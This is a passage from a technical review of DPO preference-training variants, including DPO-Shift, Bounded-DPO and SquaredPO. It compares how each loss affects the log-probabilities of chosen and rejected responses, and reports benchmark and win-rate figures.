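Chen and colleagues call the range between these two limits, here 1.25 to 1.8, the disentanglement band. Their method, reward calibration, rescales the two gradients during training to bring the ratio into the band. They report that with this method the chosen response often kept its probability while the rejected one lost it, although the chosen response may fall for a while first. On Mistral 7B, they also compared DPO with DIL-BCE, a loss that scores the two responses separately. The margin grew under both losses, but DPO lowered the log-probabilities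 of both responses, while DIL-BCE lowered only that of the rejected one.

### Weakening the push on the rejected response

Pang and colleagues tested their own loss, and the researchers who proposed reward calibration and the three methods below did the same. Xiong and colleagues had the opposite interest, since their own method was the version without the NLL term. The baselines also differ. Plain DPO lowered the chosen log-probability of Pythia 410M in *Gradient-Gated DPO* but left it above the reference in *ACPO*, so the same improvement over plain DPO could appear as a smaller fall in the first paper and a larger rise in the second.

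#### DPO-Shift

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a number $f$ below 1. They trained SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B for one epoch with a learning rate of 6e-7. Plain DPO lowered the average chosen log-probability on test pairs, and smaller values of $f$ left it higher.

For UltraFeedback, Yang and colleagues also give the perplexity of the chosen test responses, which is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token. It was 19.0 with DPO and 4.5 with DPO-Shift at an $f$ of 0.95. That is a difference of about 1.45 nats per token, or 289 nats over a 200-token response, far more than the total fall in either Zephyr log. They don't name the model behind these figures or give its perplexity before training, so the chosen responses may have lost probability under DPO-Shift too.

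A 5% change can have a large effect because the two pushes nearly cancel. In the invented pair, plain DPO gives 4 - 5 = -1, and an $f$ of 0.95 gives 4 - 4.75 = -0.75, so the first-step fall is a quarter smaller. Unlike plain DPO, the new loss also penalizes equal falls in the log-probabilities of both responses. If both fall by 40 nats, its margin drops by 2 nats times beta.

Weakening the push against the rejected response doesn't help every pair. Yang and colleagues calculated the inner product of the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses, using UltraFeedback test pairs and the SFT version of Llama 3 8B. It was positive for 71.4% of the pairs. It must have been negative for nearly all the others, which means that pushing the rejected response down helps the chosen one in those pairs.

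The drawback was a smaller margin and lower reward accuracy. Both reductions were slight with an $f$ of 0.9 or 0.95 and grew as $f$ decreased. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates answers out of 10, Llama 3 8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with an $f$ of 0.9, 6.44 with 0.95 and 6.12 with 0.5. Yang and colleagues used 0.95 for the perplexity comparison, so that setting scored slightly below plain DPO. When they tried to strengthen the push with an $f$ of 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

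#### Bounded-DPO

Cho and colleagues replace the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its probabilities under the trained and reference models. With an equal mixture, lowering the rejected response's probability can add at most 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2) to the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. At a beta of 0.1, this adds at most 0.07 to the margin, so nearly all further improvement in the loss has to come from raising the chosen response's probability.

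One study compared four losses on Qwen2.5 0.5B, training on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 5e-5. One of the losses, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty that makes each nat the chosen response's log-probability falls below its reference value count as six nats. The first three columns of results describe these runs, while the benchmark scores come from separate runs of one or three epochs at much lower learning rates.

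| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | KL divergence from reference | IFEval score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | falls | falls further | 372 | 25.3 | 27.5% |
| DPO + NLL | rises towards a probability of 1 | falls | 347 | 26.0 | 26.9% |
| DPO-Positive | rises a little | falls | 240 | 26.5 | 29.0% |
| Bounded-DPO | rises a little | falls | 177 | 27.2 | 30.0% |

The NLL term raised the chosen log-probability most but left the model almost as far from the reference as plain DPO did. After 100 passes over roughly 640 pairs, a chosen probability close to 1 is a sign of memorization. Cho and colleagues report no loss of benchmark accuracy from Bounded-DPO, but they ran each configuration only once, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

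#### A penalty that grows with the fall

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* introduces SquaredPO, a loss whose changing beta limits rises as well as falls in the chosen log-probability. If the chosen log-probability has changed by $\Delta$ nats, the chosen response contributes $\beta\,\Delta\,e^{-\Delta}$ to the margin instead of DPO's $\beta\,\Delta$. This contribution is largest at a gain of 1 nat and shrinks beyond that, so the loss doesn't reward a large rise.

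The paper follows individual chosen responses over four epochs, which few other papers do. The table covers only responses that lost probability in the first epoch and shows the share that kept losing it.

| Model and data | Loss | Fell again in epoch 2 | Fell in every epoch up to 3 | Fell in every epoch up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TL;DR | DPO | 99.99% | 99.74% | 99.63% |
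| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TL;DR | SquaredPO | 10.91% | 9.38% | 4.21% |
| Qwen2 0.5B Instruct, UltraFeedback | DPO | 93.72% | 39.99% | 35.57% |
| Qwen2 0.5B Instruct, UltraFeedback | SquaredPO | 25.56% | 6.24% | 1.64% |

Under SquaredPO, the probability of most of these responses had stopped falling by the second epoch. Under plain DPO, the probability of nearly every one kept falling in the Llama run, but in the Qwen run more than half fell in the second epoch and then stopped falling or recovered in the third. The percentages don't show how far any response's probability fell, and a probability that stops falling may still be well below its starting value.

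GPT-4 compared the Llama models' summaries with those the model wrote before preference training. DPO's summaries won 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. SquaredPO's won 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0%. The difference after one epoch is within the margin of error, and the settings were standard for DPO and not tuned for SquaredPO. SquaredPO avoided DPO's later decline, but with win rates this close to 50%, its summaries were hardly better than the earlier model's.
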